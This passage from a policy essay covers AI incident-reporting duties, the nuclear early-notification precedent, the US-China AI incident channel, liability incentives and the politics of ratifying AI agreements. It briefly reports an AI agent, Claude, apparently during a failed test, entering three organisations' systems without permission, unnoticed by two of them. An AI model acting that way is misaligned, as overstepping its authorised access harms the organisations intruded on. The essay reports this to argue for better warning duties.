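| No date | **The US government has no duty to warn the Netherlands** | Possibly nobody |
| No date | **No duty in these texts to warn the Dutch company** | Possibly nobody |

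The 24-hour rule comes closest to requiring a warning to foreign authorities, since Dutch police might be the suitable authority for a danger in a Dutch hospital. But neither state law mentions foreign authorities. The Dutch government may also learn of the incident from the EU, because reports under the code go to national authorities where applicable. If the hospital company were in Brazil, the EU code might not apply, and even if it did, the AI Office would have no duty to tell Brazil.

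Two additions would fill most of this gap. The developer could be required to warn the affected organisation within 24 hours, and the regulator to warn the foreign state within 24 hours of receiving a report. In the example, the Dutch company would know by day 11 and the Dutch government by day 14. The second duty would still help if the first failed. Anthropic could not reach one of the three affected organisations, and a national computer emergency team might have reached someone there.

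The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires something similar. Organisations in important sectors must give their authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Those authorities inform other affected member states where appropriate, but the process depends on the victim noticing the incident.

### The nuclear precedent

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect a month later.

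The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The state where it happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by whatever information would help them limit the harm. This duty covers accidents at private companies as well as government sites. Each member names a contact point that is always available. States can mark the information they provide as confidential.

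The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state took responsibility.

An AI agreement could, like the convention, require a state to give warning before anyone has proved harm abroad. A state could have to give warning when an agent has probably entered a foreign system without permission, or when someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model. A stolen model could threaten any country, so a central body would need to pass that warning to all of them. The main difference is that the victims of an AI incident may not detect it themselves. Sweden could measure the radiation, but two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing. A duty to notify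 would therefore be more valuable for AI, but a state could also break it more easily without getting caught.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have published few details of the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. The Chinese statement was only one page long, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

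| | Public information from September 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Triggers** | Undefined. At talks before the summit, US officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. |
| **Staffing** | The accounts name no office, staff or response time. |
| **First use** | The accounts report none, and the governments might keep a later use secret. |

Earlier crisis lines between the United States and China have a poor record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline that went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate line between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. China left this line unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to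 Taiwan in 2022 and after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

Supporters of an AI hotline know that hotlines have a mixed record. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued for one two years before the agreement, and the Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone". *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. These meetings would help officials learn whom to call and agree on terms. But China cancelled the maritime talks too after Pelosi's visit, so a regular schedule alone won't protect a channel from political disputes.

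The channel would be safer if a warning were useful even when nobody answers. In a short written notice, technical staff could name the affected systems, state whether the danger is continuing and give a contact. The receiving country could then protect itself without agreeing to a call or accepting the sender's account of who was to blame. Weekly test messages would show if one side had stopped monitoring the channel.

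The two governments also need to agree on which incidents warrant a message. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face intrusion and take questions. The officials could also ask whether each government would have sent a warning about it. If the trigger is a threat to national security, both might well have decided not to.

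### Over-reporting, secrecy and fear of liability

A low reporting threshold produces many reports about minor events. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports a week, of which 2 are serious, and has enough staff to examine 20. If staff choose at random, each serious report has only a 10% chance of being examined. A short standard form fixes this by letting staff sort the reports first. If sorting picks out 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the others, staff have about 12 to examine each week and will usually see both serious ones.

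Near misses can go into a periodic summary, and the EU code already lets companies report them as aggregate data. The reporting form should also work across borders. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) aims to align the AI Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's common reporting framework wherever possible.

Secrecy is partly justified because a full account of an intrusion could help someone repeat it, but the people at risk seldom need that much detail. A company could file a warning that officials may send abroad immediately, covering who may be affected and how to protect a system, and a separate technical file restricted to a few cleared staff. It could publish the wider lessons after the affected organisations had fixed the flaws. California will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. These may help researchers but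 will come too late to warn anyone.

Fear of liability gives companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose an incident would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits if it became known, and a hidden incident has a 30% chance of becoming known. A company caught hiding it would also face New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, bringing the total to $6 million. Hiding the incident would therefore cost an average of $1.8 million (30% of $6 million), while reporting it would cost $5 million. The fine would have to exceed about $11.7 million before reporting became cheaper.

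Legislators can also encourage reporting by reducing penalties for companies that report incidents. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI regulator could similarly waive its own fine when a company reports promptly and completely, unless the company had been reckless. Victims should keep the right to compensation, since otherwise they would bear the losses from someone else's failed test.

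*Incident reporting*, a proposal for a US–China system, predicts that reporting would be most feasible if it were voluntary, confidential and free of punishment. This makes sense between rival governments, since neither could punish the other's companies without causing a dispute. The same approach would be too weak within either country, because regulators need reports from the companies least willing to volunteer them.

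## Getting an agreement ratified and keeping it when governments change

The American and Chinese governments could set up a voluntary incident system without asking any legislature, and a later government could drop it just as easily. A deal that costs companies money usually needs much more support at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this kind of negotiation a two-level game, because leaders must satisfy foreign partners and domestic constituencies with the same deal. At Level I, negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement, and at Level II, people at home decide whether to accept it. Putnam counts any such decision as ratification, including a labour union's refusal to cooperate.

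A country's "win-set" is the set of international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two countries can make a deal only if it lies in both win-sets, and neither legislature can amend it without reopening the talks.

### Two countries negotiate an audit requirement

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many days a year outside auditors must spend at each frontier developer. A's legislature would reject anything under 20 days. B's legislature would reject anything above a certain limit, and that limit is lower if B's constitution requires more votes for ratification, because the additional votes come from more reluctant legislators. For simplicity, suppose also that the negotiators always settle on the midpoint of the range both countries accept.

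| Vote that B needs | Most days B can ratify | Deals both can ratify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60 | 20 to 60 days | 40 days |
| Two-thirds | 40 | 20 to 40 days | 30 days |
| Three-quarters | 15 | None | No deal |

The two-thirds rule helps B's negotiator, who can truthfully say that B's legislature will accept no more than 40 days of audits. This saves B's companies 10 days. American negotiators used the same tactic when they warned Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Under the three-quarters rule, no deal is possible, even if both governments would prefer 20 days to no deal.

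Negotiators rarely know these limits exactly. If B's negotiator agrees to 35 days and the real limit is 30, B will break its promise without having meant to cheat. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection". Better inspections can't prevent it, so A should assess how B's legislature is likely to vote as carefully as it examines B's data centres.

A package deal can widen a win-set. B's legislators might accept 25 days under the three-quarters rule if A also recognised B's safety tests, so that B's companies didn't have to repeat the work. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. A faction in each government already wanted the policy but had been too weak to get it through alone. Putnam believes neither government would have acted the same way without the summit, though he admits this is hard to prove.

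He also expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and bargain harder, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail. This fits AI fairly well for now, since the United States has most of the leading developers and computing power. A serious incident could quickly change what Americans think they would lose without a deal.

### Ratification in the United States, the EU and China

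| | Who approves a major binding agreement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Two-thirds of the senators present, for a treaty | A minority of 34 senators can block it |
| **European Union** | The member governments in the Council, usually with the European Parliament's consent | Some agreements also need ratification by every member state |
| **China** | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Outsiders can't see the bargaining that comes first |

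The EU's Council can approve agreements on most subjects with the support of 15 of the 27 governments, if they represent 65% of the population. But national security remains each member's own responsibility, so every member might also have to ratify an AI security treaty. The trade agreement that the EU and Canada signed in 2016 needed ratification by every member, and several had still not ratified it in 2025. Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, which is one way to limit the delay.

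China's legislature is unlikely to reject a treaty that the Communist Party's leaders support, but those leaders still have to deal with ministries, security services and companies. Putnam notes that ratification need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. Chinese negotiators may face limits at home, but other governments can't measure those limits by counting legislative votes. They also can't expect a Chinese court or opposition party to stop the leadership from reversing its decision.

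American presidents can choose among several legal forms:

| Form | Approval | Binding under international law? | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Yes | Usually by giving the notice that the treaty requires |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within existing legal powers, or with majorities in both houses of Congress | Yes | Usually by giving notice; any law Congress passed stays in force |
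| Political declaration | The president or other officials | No | At any time |

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is a political declaration by this classification. Turning it into a treaty would be difficult. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote in a November letter (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026) that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the next Senate. Even if all 56 supported an AI treaty, they would need 11 Republicans to reach two-thirds. An ordinary bill would need only four, since ending debate takes 60 votes. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so federal AI legislation probably needs Trump's signature until his term ends in January 2029.

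### What the Senate's position on Kyoto shows

In the Byrd–Hagel resolution of July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 to oppose any climate agreement that limited emissions from rich countries without also limiting those from developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Five months later, negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, which required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level and set no limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

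The senators had published two of their conditions, and the American negotiators accepted a deal that violated at least the first. An AI treaty that restrained American developers and exempted Chinese ones would probably meet the same objection. But the resolution wasn't binding and the Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol, so we don't know how many senators would have held out. Kyoto also doesn't show that the Senate would reject an AI treaty with equal duties for China. Cutting emissions would have affected energy costs across the economy, while audits of frontier models would apply to a few companies.

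### What the Iran deal shows

President Obama avoided the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires when he made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and five other powers. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep at most 300 kg of it for 15 years, in return for relief from sanctions. The State Department described the deal as a set of political commitments. Congress had given itself a chance to reject the deal, but only 58 senators voted to advance a resolution doing so, two short of the 60 needed. The deal therefore survived with the support of 42 senators, while a treaty would have needed 67.

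President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main nuclear commitments. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and later accumulated the highly enriched uranium that inspectors lost track of in 2025.

The Iran deal shows that good verification can't save an agreement once a new government wants to leave. A treaty might not have lasted either. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union by 88–2 in 1972, and the United States withdrew under George W. Bush in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Opponents of the Iran deal also disliked its contents, including the dates on which limits expired, and Senate approval would not have removed those objections. An agreement therefore needs some support in the party likely to govern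 next, whatever its legal form.

### Reversals in American AI policy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

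The US AI Safety Institute survived with a different mandate. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems. The department also told it to guard against foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American companies. CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements, so foreign institutes could continue some technical work with it, although its duties now included opposing some of their governments' rules.

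In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous, and agencies to consider withholding some federal grants. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. California's frontier law took effect weeks later, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. The Senate had already voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

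By June 2026 the administration was itself arranging tests of frontier models and using export controls to restrict two of them. A foreign government that relied on federal policy would have had to change its plans twice in 17 months. State laws have been steadier, but Congress could still override them, and states can't sign treaties.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

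Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's House office says in a release that the bill would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft. But the state frontier laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so the bill could still displace much of them. Foreign regulators would gain a single federal system to recognise, which might justify losing state rules if the federal audits were at least as good as those in Illinois.

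Senate negotiators drafted stronger measures, including a legal duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By late September, talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identifies Trump's opposition to regulation as another obstacle.

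The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest but has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. In his letter, Hickenlooper asks Democratic leaders to consider a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He also wants a plan for outside evaluation from the first day of the new Congress, and possibly a Senate committee devoted to AI.

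Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe, but wouldn't end the differences between states. Public opinion should help, since 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI in a poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But that figure includes everyone from supporters of a short safety report to supporters of a ban, so negotiators can't learn much from it about which treaty could win 67 Senate votes.

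### Making commitments last

Suppose five countries sign an agreement, and each has a 20% chance of electing a government that leaves within four years. If these chances are independent, there is only a 33% chance that all five will still be members after four years. If leaving is harder and each country's chance of leaving falls to 5%, the chance that all five remain rises to 77%. An agreement should therefore make leaving harder and be able to survive one departure.

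**Implementing legislation** is the best protection in the United States, because repealing it takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. The 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention would stay in force even if a president withdrew the country from the convention. Officials can still neglect a law they dislike, and the Treasury did something close to this when it exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Legislators could let state governments sue when a federal agency fails to carry out a specific duty, although courts might limit who can bring such cases.

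**Secure funding** matters because a regulator without evaluators can't carry out its duties. In February 2026, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill that would authorise CAISI's work in law, according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026). Congress would still have to approve the money separately, normally each year. Fees on developers would help, and the US nuclear regulator already recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees. Funding can't guarantee independence, however. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision lets the president fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic News* (2026) notes. Congress would probably struggle to give the heads of a new AI commission more protection.

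A treaty can **take effect only after key states join**, which reassures governments that they won't carry the burden alone but also gives reluctant states leverage. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including rich countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for 17%, so once the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. It did not take effect until 2005. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which requires 44 named states to ratify, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect. A cap on frontier AI training should wait for the United States and China because it would achieve little without them, but an agreement to share incident warnings could start with any two countries.

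Requiring notice of withdrawal gives partners time to respond. North Korea's exit showed how little three months' notice can achieve. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice, but the United States has still left it twice. In an AI agreement, a year's notice would at least keep inspectors in place for a useful period, since a very large data centre can finish a frontier training run in about a month. Congress can also make withdrawal harder. A 2023 law forbids the president to take the United States out of NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it.

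**Domestic duties triggered by other countries' laws** are a good way for a country to avoid acting alone. In the earlier two-country example, if A's law takes effect only when B adopts equivalent safeguards, A no longer risks the 7-unit loss, and B can't benefit from A's safeguards without adopting its own. But if each law takes effect only after the other does, neither ever will, so both should start on a fixed date after the second country passes its law.

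Someone also has to decide what counts as equivalent. In the late 2000s, the EU offered to raise its 2020 target for cutting emissions from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments, but it never adopted the higher target. An AI law could reduce that uncertainty by listing the duties a partner must adopt and naming an official who must publish a decision within 60 days.

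### Leaving room for revision

AI changes too quickly for legislators to set every detail in law. At the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, frontier training compute would grow 625-fold during one four-year presidential term. Review dates can force officials to reconsider a rule, but if the rule expires unless legislators renew it, opponents can easily end it by doing nothing. It is safer to keep the old rule in force until a new one replaces it.

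The Montreal Protocol has a useful method for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries is enough, and the change binds every member. American courts may not enforce such changes automatically, however. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a different kind of decision by the protocol's members was not enforceable law in the United States. An AI statute should therefore specify how an international change to a compute threshold would become domestic law.

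Adjustable thresholds also let a hostile government weaken the rules without repealing them. It could raise a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations and exempt every existing model. To limit this, a statute could let the regulator change the threshold by at most a factor of ten a year without a new vote in the legislature. That would keep up with fivefold annual growth in compute, but a government that wanted to reach 10³⁰ without a vote would have to raise the threshold publicly four years in a row. The duties to test models, secure weights and report incidents would stay in the statute.

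Voters should still be able to change course, and early rules may be wrong. Wassenaar's members needed four years to fix their controls on intrusion software. Making an agreement too hard to leave can also stop it from being ratified. In the audit example, B's legislature might accept 40 days if B could leave after a year's notice, but only 15 if B were committed for a decade. Since A insists on at least 20 days, the two countries would then be unable to agree on a ten-year commitment.
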